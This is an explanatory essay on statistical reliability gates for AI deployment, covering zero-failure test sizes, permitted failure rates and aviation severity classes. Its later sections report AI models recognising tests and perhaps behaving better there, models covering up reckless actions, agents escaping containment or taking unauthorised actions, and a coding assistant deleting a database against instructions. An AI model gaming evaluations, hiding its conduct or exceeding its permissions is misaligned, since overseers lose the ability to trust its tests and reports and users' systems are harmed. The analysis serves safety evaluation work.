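# Reliability gates for deploying increasingly capable AI systems

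## What a reliability gate is and how much testing it takes

A reliability gate is a rule that lets people deploy a system, or deploy it more widely, only when evidence shows that its failures are rare enough for the intended use. Such rules are older than modern AI. STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety authority, has required that a reactor's emergency shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence", where a demand is an occasion on which the reactor has to shut down. This requirement has most of the parts of a gate: an event that counts as a failure, a unit of use (the demand), a numerical limit, and a standard of evidence, though "good" is vague.

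AI developers face the same sort of decision when they entrust a system with other people's code, accounts or machinery. Some argue that the permitted failure rate should fall as systems grow more capable. Whether that is sensible, or even possible, depends on what a failure rate means and how much testing is needed to demonstrate one.

### Capability and reliability

A system's capability is what it can do, and its reliability is how often it does it without failing under stated conditions. A coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) that solves a hard problem in one attempt out of four has shown a capability, but anyone who relies on it for that problem will get a failure three times out of four. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies the methods of industrial reliability engineering to AI. It argues that average benchmark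 accuracy measures only capability, not the probability that the system will work correctly, and without unacceptable side effects, every time someone uses it.

On their account a reliability claim means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

The definition of failure has to cover both the result and how the system reached it. If an agent produces the right report after logging in to a database it had no permission to open, it has failed. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. This is harder to apply because, as they concede, the reasoning a model writes down may be a rationalisation after the fact. They count it as a success when a system notices that it lacks grounds for a conclusion and passes the case to a human. That seems right, but it means a system that declined every task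 would have a perfect record. A gate therefore needs to require some minimum of useful work as well as limit failures.

The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools, permissions and conditions for which the claim holds. An agent that can only read files has a different envelope from the same agent with permission to delete them, so evidence that one is reliable doesn't show that the other is. Evidence consists of tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and it applies to the exact configuration that was tested.

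The configuration can matter more than the model. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports on language models that turn plain-language requirements into SysML v2, a formal language in which engineers describe systems. On a single attempt, 309 of 604 outputs conformed to the rules of the language. Once an automatic checker fed errors back to the models for correction, all 604 did. The same models thus had a failure rate of 49% in one arrangement and no observed failures in the other. (Failure here means breaking the rules of the language. A definition that also counted outputs which misstate the requirement might give a less flattering figure.)

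### Units, nines and severity

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use that produced them. The natural unit of exposure depends on the system. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) distinguishes functions that act on demand, such as a reactor shutdown, from functions that run continuously, such as flight control. Engineers give failure rates per demand for the first kind and per hour for the second. For cars the usual unit is the mile, and for AI agents it may be the run, the hour of work or the tool call. When the rate is constant, its inverse is the average time between failures. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes this average as a measure for AI regulation.

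The choice of unit can make a system look more reliable than it is. If an agent fails once in 1,000 tool calls and a typical run takes 200 calls, about 18% of runs will contain a failure, assuming failures are independent. Raw failure counts are even more misleading because they leave out how much each system was used. In the California reports that Pan and colleagues examine, Waymo's test cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times between December 2017 and November 2019, and Zoox's did so 58 times. But Zoox's rate was about seven times Waymo's, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with 0.083.

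Engineers often state reliability in "nines". Three nines is 99.9% success, or one failure in 1,000, and five nines is 99.999%, or one in 100,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) cites OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks, on which GPT-5.2-Thinking avoided violations 99.9441% of the time. That is a little better than three nines, or about 559 violations per million queries.

The severity of failures matters as much as their frequency. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. By this kind of measure, an agent that makes a $10 mistake once in 100 runs is equivalent to one that makes a $10,000 mistake once in 100,000 runs, since both cost ten cents a run on average. Yet few buyers would treat them alike, and refunds can't undo some harms. Pan and colleagues note that agents tend to have many harmless failures and a few catastrophic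 ones. Safety engineers deal with this pattern by sorting failures into severity classes and setting a stricter limit for each worse class. Civil aviation's classes run from minor to catastrophic. The international standard IEC 61508, which governs safety-related electronics, has four levels of required reliability. As Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate them, the levels for functions that run on demand range from fewer than one failure in 10 demands to fewer than one in 10,000. For continuous functions, they range from fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours to fewer than one in 100 million.

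### The decision rule

Suppose a developer sets the limit at 5 failures per 1,000 runs, tests the system 1,000 times and sees 3 failures. The observed rate is under the limit, but a system with a true rate of 7 per 1,000 would fail 3 times or fewer in about 8% of such tests, so the result does not rule out a true rate that high. The developer needs an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate that remains compatible with the results at a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. For 3 failures in 1,000 runs, the bound is about 7.7 per 1,000.

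The developer may deploy only if the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is below the limit. This rule requires the developer to show that the system is reliable enough. In the example the bound is above the limit, so the developer may not deploy, even though nobody has shown that the system is too unreliable. With 3 failures, the developer would have needed 1,549 runs to pass, according to the table in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems* by Tal, McCollin and Bendell.

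Researchers already apply the rule to AI agents, usually with a lower bound on the success rate instead of an upper bound on the failure rate. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, passes an agent only if that lower bound reaches the required level. *READY or Not* (2026) applies the rule to agents that either handle a case themselves or refer it to a human reviewer. It uses one set of cases to choose how confident an agent must be to keep a case, then fixes that threshold before the evaluation on 375 others, so that nobody can tune it to the test. The bound covers only the cases the agent keeps. The paper assumes a success rate for the reviewers, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

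Even with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a limit, the true rate could be far above it. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, call it dangerously misleading to treat such confidence as nearly the same as knowing that the rate is below the limit. Even on the most favorable interpretation, a 99% bound leaves a 1% chance that the true rate lies anywhere between the limit and certain failure. The bound also doesn't give the probability that the system will get through a year of use without failing. If one starts with no opinion about the failure rate (a uniform prior, in Bayesian terms), n runs without failure give only about an even chance that the next n will also go without one.

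### The size of a zero-failure test

The simplest gate is a zero-failure test, which a system passes only if a set number of runs produces no failure at all. Its length follows from a short calculation. Let p be the limit, and imagine a system whose true failure rate is exactly p. Each run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident, the developer picks n so that such a system would get through only 5% of the time:

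(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3%. For 99% confidence, the constant rises from 3 to 4.6.

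| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free runs, 95% confidence | Failure-free runs, 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test at one run a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 460,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 6 years |
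| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 46 million | 57 years |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | about 460 million | 570 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 5,700 years |

Each extra nine of reliability requires ten times as many tests, while raising the confidence level adds comparatively few. Software has one advantage over hardware, which is that a developer can run a thousand copies in parallel and cut 5,700 years of testing to under six. Someone still has to write or sample three billion realistic inputs and judge the results. The bottom row corresponds to the aircraft industry's target for catastrophic failures, which applies per hour of flight.

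### The price of strictness

Testing against a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs if no failures are allowed. Bad systems are likely to fail this test, as they should, but so are fairly good ones. The table below gives the chance of passing for systems of different quality, both on this test and on one that allows a single failure, which requires 47,437 runs according to Tal and colleagues.

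| True failure rate | Passes with no failure in 29,956 runs | Passes with at most one failure in 47,437 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 (twice the limit) | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 (at the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 92% |
| 1 in a million | 97% | 99.9% |

A system ten times better than the limit still has about a one in four chance of failing the zero-failure test. To have a 95% chance of passing, it must be about 58 times better than the limit. Engineers call the chance of accepting an unacceptable system the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting an acceptable one the producer's risk. The zero-failure test fixes the consumer's risk at 5% but sets no limit on the producer's risk. Tal and colleagues defend that choice for safety-critical systems because rejecting a product costs money, while accepting a bad one may kill people, and the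 two losses should not be measured on the same scale.

Allowing a single failure lengthens the test by 58% and cuts the rejection rate for the system whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit from 26% to 8%. But allowing failures doesn't help much when the true rate is close to the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) makes the same point about certifying policies that software has learned by trial and error. A policy with no failures needs about 45 trial episodes to meet a 5% limit at 90% confidence, but the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

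The developer also has to set the number of allowed failures before testing starts. Tal and colleagues propose a more flexible scheme. For a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 runs, a system passes if it completes 2,995 runs with no failures, 4,742 with one, 6,294 with two, and so on up to a deadline. Each test has a consumer's risk of 5% by itself, but a system that can try them in turn has several chances to pass. In their simulation of 100 test histories with a cut-off of 6,300 runs, a system exactly at the limit passed 11% of the time, and a direct calculation gives about 9%. They conclude that the scheme meets the 5% requirement, but both figures exceed it.

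The problem is general, because testers look at results as they come in. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often they look. It uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each run that the probability in question is below some level. If it is not, the bets are fair or worse, and the gambler is unlikely ever to grow rich. Great wealth is therefore evidence that the probability is below that level, whenever the tester checks.

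The procedure bounds the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The rationale is that a developer can fix or plan for the failures already seen. On a collection of real coding-agent sessions containing 538 kinds of failure, the procedure took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. A zero-failure test for a 10% limit takes only 29 runs. The procedure takes longer because new kinds of failure keep turning up for a long stretch at the start. A low bound on unseen failures doesn't mean a low failure rate, since an agent could repeat a known failure many times without changing the bound, so known failures need a separate limit.

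### What has to hold for the numbers to mean anything

Littlewood and Wright describe a case in which the conditions for a zero-failure test nearly held, as they seldom do in tests of AI systems. An electricity company wanted to show that the software in a reactor's primary protection system failed at most once in 1,000 demands. The parties agreed that the company's simulator could generate demands statistically representative of real ones and that they could judge each response correctly. The plan was for 5,000 demands without failure, slightly more than the 4,603 that 99% confidence requires.

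**Independence.** The formula multiplies probabilities, so it requires runs to be independent. If the prompt largely determines whether the system fails, running 300 prompts 100 times each may give little more information than running each once. Agents with memory can also break independence, because what an agent stores in one run can affect the next. Ladkin and Littlewood require that software start every run from a defined state and that its chance of failure stay constant. Whether real software can meet such conditions is disputed. Daniels and Tudor argue that modelling software runs as independent trials is flawed. Ladkin replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that their examples break the conditions any such model has to meet. They can both be right, since the model may be sound but fit few products. Randomness in a language model's output is not a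 problem by itself, and Li and colleagues allow for it in their set-up.

Test inputs need to match real use, because measured accuracy depends on the mix of inputs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester whose pictures are 90% cats measures 94% accuracy, and one whose pictures are 90% dogs measures 86%. With the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in testing and later use must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. No input in the records of its earlier use switches the mode on, but a new customer's equipment occasionally sends one that does, and each time the software stops doing its job.

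Taken literally, their condition would rule out almost every AI product. How much mismatch is acceptable depends on the gate's failure limit. If one request in 5,000 is of a type missing from the test, and the system always fails on that type, those failures alone amount to twice a limit of 1 in 10,000. Testers can correct for some mismatch by giving more weight to results on tasks that are more common in real use than in the test, as Li and colleagues do, but only if they know the proportions.

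**An unchanged system.** Pan and colleagues recommend that developers document every change of model, prompt, tool or policy and retest whatever it affects, since the old evidence may no longer apply. This matters most when a developer repairs a fault after a failed test. Tal and colleagues would then restart the count from zero, because they consider the repaired software a different product. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence against the whole system and the repair doesn't erase it. In the reactor example, a failure on the 1,000th demand should raise the next requirement from about 4,600 to 5,635 demands without failure, and a failure on the first demand should raise it to 6,634. The new test may be shorter than the old one only if the failure came after the 2,033rd demand. Even these figures assume that the repair introduced no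 new fault. A developer who keeps resubmitting will also pass eventually. A system exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of passing a 95% test at least once in fourteen attempts.

A reliability test needs a correct judge to decide whether each run was a failure. If the judge misses half of all failures, 30,000 apparently perfect runs support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. For AI systems, the judge is often another language model because people cannot read millions of transcripts. Li and colleagues keep their bound valid by having a person check a random sample of the automatic verdicts. In their experiment, this cut the number of human-quality labels from 3,045 to 896 but lengthened the test from 3,045 sessions to 8,943.

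### When testing cannot reach the limit

Testing becomes impractical at some point down the first table. A developer with a stricter limit can use statistical methods that search for rare failures instead of waiting for them, or make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results are one kind of evidence in a safety case. Ladkin and Littlewood write that statistical evaluation alone rarely establishes enough confidence in critical software, and that knowledge of its internal design rarely does either. They want a safety case that uses statistics to document why the assumptions behind the statistics hold.

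The reactor's software had to meet a limit of only 1 failure in 1,000 demands because other defences stood behind it, above all a simple secondary system that contained no software. Suppose, for illustration, that the secondary system also fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two fail independently, both will fail together once in a million demands, and the engineers can support that figure with a few thousand tests of each system instead of three million tests of the pair. A common-cause failure, in which one event or shared flaw brings down both, would invalidate this calculation, so the engineers have to argue in the safety case that none is likely. That is fairly easy to argue when the second system is a simple device without software, but much harder when one language model checks another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together,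 and they warn against multiplying reliabilities unless there is evidence of independence.

Mathematical proof can shorten the test too. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a limit of one failure in a billion, which would take about three billion runs to test by sampling alone. If a proof shows that a program is correct on all inputs except a small region, only that region needs testing. If the region accounts for a millionth of real use, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 inside it would be low enough, and about 3,000 runs there would be enough to test for it. This requires knowing how often real use falls in the region. No proof of that kind exists for a large language model in open use.

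For AI systems, Pan and colleagues recommend a written "reliability case" stating the intended function, the operating envelope, the definition of failure, the measurements, the tests, the monitoring, and the changes that would invalidate the evidence. They want developers to write it before giving a system more autonomy, and to require human confirmation for irreversible actions until the controls have proved reliable in the field. None of this settles how strong the argument must be. An outsider can quickly recompute a confidence bound, but there is no agreed procedure for combining a design analysis with the result of a failure-free test, so a safety case leaves part of the decision to the reviewer's judgement.

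## Why the permitted failure rate may fall as capability rises

Someone has to choose a limit on a system's failure rate before a test can show that the system meets it. One way is to decide how much harm is tolerable in a year and work backwards to a failure rate per run. That rate depends on how people use the system, and most of the case for stricter limits on more capable AI rests on how capability changes that use.

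### From tolerated harm to a permitted rate

Suppose people run a system N times a year and each run fails with probability p. The system then fails Np times a year on average. Reviewers, monitoring software and other safeguards catch a fraction c of these failures in time, so Np(1 − c) get through. If each of those does harm S, the expected harm in a year is N × p × S × (1 − c). Setting this equal to the tolerated harm B and solving for p gives the permitted failure rate:

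p = B / (N × S × (1 − c)).

B and S can be in any unit, such as dollars or injuries, as long as both use the same one. If failures differ greatly in severity, the developer can apply the formula separately to each severity class, with its own B. The formula treats a failure that someone catches as causing no loss. This is roughly right for a faulty code change that a reviewer rejects, but less accurate if the repair takes a week.

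Suppose a coding agent has two deployments, one internal and one public, and a severe failure is the permanent loss of a customer's data. The developer will tolerate one uncaught severe failure a year in each deployment, so B / S = 1. A company runs the internal agent 10,000 times a day, and its safeguards catch 99% of severe failures. Customers run the public agent a million times a day, and its safeguards catch 50%.

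| | Internal agent | Public agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a year | 3.65 million | 365 million |
| Share of severe failures that safeguards catch | 99% | 50% |
| Permitted failure rate | 1 in 36,500 | 1 in 182.5 million |
| Severe failures a year at that rate | 100 (safeguards catch 99) | 2 (safeguards catch 1) |
| Zero-failure test, 95% confidence | about 109,000 runs | about 547 million runs |
| Zero-failure test, 99% confidence | about 168,000 runs | about 840 million runs |
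| Time for the 95% test at one run a minute | 11 weeks | 1,040 years |

The public agent's limit is 5,000 times stricter because its heavier use contributes a factor of 100 and its weaker safeguards a factor of 50. These limits allow an average of one uncaught failure a year, so a system exactly at its limit has a 63% chance of at least one in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more.

A zero-failure test takes about 3/p runs. If one failure a year is tolerated, that equals 3 × (1 − c) years of the system's ordinary use, whatever the volume. The internal agent completes that many runs in 11 days, but the public agent needs a year and a half, and its developer will probably have replaced the model by then. The developer also needs the evidence before the public agent launches, so it can't come from live use.

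The internal agent's looser limit depends heavily on its reviewers. If they catch 98% of severe failures instead of 99%, twice as many get through, and the limit should be 1 in 73,000. An error of one percentage point in the public agent's catch rate would change its limit by only 2%. Anyone who relies on a very high catch rate therefore has to measure it precisely.

### How capability changes the terms

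The formula has no term for capability, so a better model changes the permitted rate only if it changes how much people use the system, how much harm a failure can do, or how many failures people catch. It tends to change all three.

People give more work to more capable systems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model can do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. Staff across the company use it for coding, generating data and other work, often as an autonomous agent.

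Longer tasks also tighten the limit on each step. If a run of the public agent contains 200 tool calls and any of them can cause a severe failure, the limit becomes about one severe failure per 36.5 billion calls. Long tasks may also involve several agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents delegated work down a hierarchy. In some set-ups, deeper delegation led to more unauthorised actions even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

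The harm from a failure depends on the system's permissions and abilities. An agent that can write to a database can destroy it, and one with a company's payment details can spend its money. As for abilities, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no need for human guidance along the way. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions for this reason.

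Human review tends to shrink as use grows. If checking a run takes one minute, the internal agent's 10,000 daily runs would require about 21 full-time reviewers, and the public agent's million about 2,100. A good record also makes people check less. Anthropic writes that it gave Mythos Preview more access and less frequent supervision than earlier models because it had seen unprecedented reliability in testing and early use.

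Anthropic rates the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it considers the model its best-aligned so far, meaning that the model's behaviour comes closest to what its developer intends. It compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide. Clients hire such a guide for harder climbs and follow the guide to more dangerous places, so they may be in more danger than with a careless novice. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that more capable models can do more harm if they fail.

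In the formula, the failure rate fell, but N × S × (1 − c) rose faster. If a new model gets ten times as much use, can do twice as much harm per failure, and has safeguards that miss twice the share of failures, the permitted rate falls by a factor of 40. Even if the new model fails a tenth as often as the old one, the expected harm quadruples. Anthropic concludes that its present level of risk mitigation will not be enough and that it has to improve its mitigations faster. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged these errors tolerable at this level of capability but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for much stronger models.

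Anthropic gives no number for any of the terms, so its assessment supports a lower permitted failure rate for more capable systems but doesn't establish how much lower. The assessment covers only harmful actions that go against the model's intended character and explicitly excludes honest mistakes. The same reasoning should apply to mistakes, since a mistaken deletion also does more damage when the agent has wider access, but Anthropic did not assess that.

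### Tests that the model recognises

A clean run in a zero-failure test is evidence only if the system would have behaved the same way in real use. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its test runs, behaves perfectly in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Then n clean runs provide as much evidence as n(1 − r) clean runs of a model that can't recognise tests. If r is 90%, the internal agent needs 1.09 million clean runs instead of 109,000. If r is 100%, no number of runs is enough. The permitted rate stays the same, but the developer needs more evidence, or evidence of another kind, to show that the model meets it.

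In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that over a stretch of training meant only to raise the model's capabilities, the share of alignment-test samples in which it wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. That training included no alignment tests. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, also from 2025, found that GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. Apollo said it therefore couldn't rule out that the model behaves better in its tests than elsewhere.

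Schoen and Nitishinskaya also checked real traffic for "metagaming", their term for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates and the 48% in the tests come from different models and tasks, so they can't be compared precisely, but the large gap suggests that the tests looked quite different from ordinary work.

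Counting how often a model writes about tests can mislead in both directions. In one o3 scenario that pressures the model to falsify log entries, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between late capability training and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. This could be a great success, or the model may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell the difference. Metagaming also does not always improve behaviour. In several of their scenarios, the model reasoned about oversight at length and still misbehaved at a high rate.

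Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a simple classifier to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by a model's internal activity. It did better than chance in all six open-weight models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that the model had detected the test. The models were fairly small, and an internal difference between the two kinds of prompt need not affect behaviour. But the result does mean that answers with no mention of a test are weak evidence that a model hasn't detected one.

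Another approach is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. They scored each model by how reliably it ranked test transcripts as more test-like than real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest. These scores measure how well models can tell the difference when asked, but a model at work may never consider the question.

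Newer models are not always more likely to say they are being tested. According to Forkast, a trade publication, Apollo Research found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. But Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 made them significantly more often than earlier models. Neither finding shows how often the models recognised a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested, which left the developer with less evidence.

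Developers have partial remedies. Anthropic relies chiefly on monitored use by its own staff, where there is no test to recognise. It also repeated its behavioural tests on Mythos Preview after suppressing the model's internal signals related to being tested. Cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse increased modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little. That is somewhat reassuring, though Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that behaved well only in tests. Staff use, meanwhile, includes few of the extreme or hostile situations in which severe failures are most likely. Testing those situations requires artificial scenarios, which a capable model may recognise.

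### Attackers choose their inputs

A failure rate is an average over the inputs that users happen to send, but attackers look for an input that makes the system fail and send it repeatedly. A weakness that ordinary users trigger once in 200 million runs would not stop the public agent from passing its gate, yet an attacker who found it could exploit it a thousand times a day.

As a model becomes more capable, attackers have more reason to search for its weaknesses. If control of a model becomes worth ten times as much to a thief, the thief can afford to spend up to ten times as much looking for a weakness, and a model with the same flaws will fail more often. N × p is then no longer a good estimate of the number of failures, because p depends on how hard people try to cause them.

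Newer models seem harder to break. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In Anthropic's overall comparison, however, it was about level with the company's other recent models. It is unknown whether these gains have kept pace with the attackers' incentives. A gate for a valuable model needs both a statistical test and an adversarial one, in which skilled people try to break the system and the developer records how much effort it took.

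### Objections

Some would say that the permitted failure rate need not fall, because more capable models are also more reliable. There is evidence for this view. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond their authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models.

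Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, accept the argument only for a perfectly accurate model, which would also be perfectly consistent. Less accurate models can have the same accuracy but differ greatly in consistency. One may fail on the same recognisable tasks every time, so its users can avoid giving it those tasks, while another fails on different tasks in each run. In their tests, recent models had improved in calibration and safety but hardly in consistency. The trend isn't uniform across Anthropic's models either, since Mythos 5 did slightly worse on alignment than the older Mythos Preview.

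Even if greater capability always reduced failures, it would lower the failure rate a system achieves and leave the permitted rate unchanged. If capability does have this effect, strong models will pass strict gates easily, and the gates will add little burden beyond the testing. The number of trials also affects how low a true failure rate Astra's score of zero supports. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

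A more practical objection, and a correct one, is that the model doesn't have to meet the limit alone, because safeguards outside it can catch some of its failures. Under the formula, improving the safeguards so that the public agent's catch rate rose from 50% to 99.9% would loosen its limit from 1 in 182.5 million to 1 in 365,000 and shrink its zero-failure test from 547 million runs to 1.1 million. The developer would also have to demonstrate the catch rate, which it could do at 95% confidence by staging about 3,000 severe failures and catching every one. The two tests together would still be about 500 times shorter than the original one, although the chance that at least one of them gives a misleading result can be as high as 10%.

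The value of this saving depends on how closely the staged failures resemble those the model would really produce, and stronger models may produce failures that are harder to spot. Anthropic saw early versions of Mythos Preview take reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, apparently cover up what they had done. A safeguard must also act in time. An overnight review can catch a bad code change before release, but it can't recall a payment. And a safeguard that shares the model's blind spots will miss the failures that matter most. Aircraft engineers know this problem well from redundant components that fail for the same reason.

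Delay also has a cost. Suppose the public agent would bring its users $100 million a year in benefits and each severe failure would cost $1 million. Holding the agent back for a year and a half would forgo $150 million in benefits. If its true failure rate were ten times the limit, the uncaught failures would cost $10 million a year, so on a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the developer should have launched it at once. The mistake in this example was to set B at one failure a year without considering the agent's value.

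The comparison is much less clear when the people harmed aren't the ones who benefit, or when money can't repair the harm. Developers also rarely have to choose between waiting and a full launch. They can begin with few users and heavy review, as with the internal agent, and widen access as evidence accumulates. Coding assistants spread in roughly this way. Rabanser and colleagues attribute their wide adoption, despite imperfect reliability, to a person approving the output before it takes effect.

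In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) also argues that language models have stayed mostly in lower-stakes work because they can't offer the guarantees that safety-critical fields require, and that this has sharply limited their benefits. Rather than propose a lower standard, he wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in systems that could meet the current one, mainly systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules.

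The strongest objection is that a system safer than what it replaces may deserve a looser limit. For example, if clerks handle 365 million cases a year, make a severe error in 1 case in 10,000, and have colleagues who catch half of those errors, they cause 18,250 uncaught failures a year. An AI system with one uncaught failure in 200,000 cases would cut that to 1,825. A gate that tolerates only one failure a year would reject the system, leaving 16,425 avoidable failures a year.

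A developer who takes this view would set B equal to the harm that people cause now. If they fail at rate h and safeguards catch a fraction c₀ of their failures, the permitted rate becomes

p = h × (1 − c₀) / (1 − c).

Heavier use (N) and worse outcomes (S) no longer tighten the limit on the failure rate, because the old and new systems do the same work with the same consequences. Only weaker review still tightens it. Much of the case for tightening therefore assumes a fixed budget of harm, which is a choice and isn't always a good one.

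The substitution is legitimate only if the AI does the same work. Much of the growth in N comes from tasks that nobody did before because they were too slow or too expensive, so there are no human failures to offset. S may not cancel either, because a clerk's mistake usually affects one case, while copies of one model can make the same mistake in thousands of cases at once. The fair comparison is with the best available alternative, which may be clerks with an AI assistant rather than clerks alone. The argument for a looser limit is strongest for a like-for-like replacement where someone has measured how often people fail at the same cases, and it is weak for an open-ended agent.

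### Capability without autonomy

Capability affects the permitted failure rate only through the other terms, so a stronger model doesn't need a stricter gate if those terms don't change. Suppose a company has a model that summarises maintenance records for engineers. It can read the records but can't change them or contact anything else, and an engineer checks every summary. If the company installs a much better model in the same role, with the same volume of work and the same checks, then N, S and c stay the same, and so does the permitted rate. The new model still has to pass the test, but it should do so more easily than the old one did.

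Autonomy is a better guide than capability to how strict the gate should be. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but is unacceptable if it acts without a human. Weak systems can do a lot of damage once they have wide permissions. Rabanser and colleagues list incidents including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Carchidi suggests that a US government working group consider "Autonomy Readiness Levels", a set of measures for systems that have to carry out instructions by themselves as circumstances change.

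Capability and permissions can't be separated completely, because a permission limits a system only to the extent that the system can't get around it. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions, and Pan and colleagues cite cyber evaluations in which agents broke out of their supposed containment and affected real systems. They advise treating an agent's authority like that of an untrusted service account (an automated login with only the access it needs) and enforcing its limits through controls the agent cannot waive. A company that puts a stronger model into a narrow role can keep the old failure limit if it also checks that the restrictions hold against the new model.

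## Aircraft systems and the billion-hour target

Civil aviation has the best-known scheme of severity classes, each with its own failure limit set by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The limit for the worst class is about one occurrence per billion flight hours. Nobody can test software to that level, so the industry has had to rely on something else.

### Limits that follow severity

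The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) covers "failure conditions", which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as a tail surface moving without a command.

| Class | Typical effects | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
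| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

Failures that don't affect safety have no limit, and manufacturers need not prove that they meet the limit for minor failures. The limits are averages over the whole life of every aircraft of a type. They are also approximate, and for the two strictest classes the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit.

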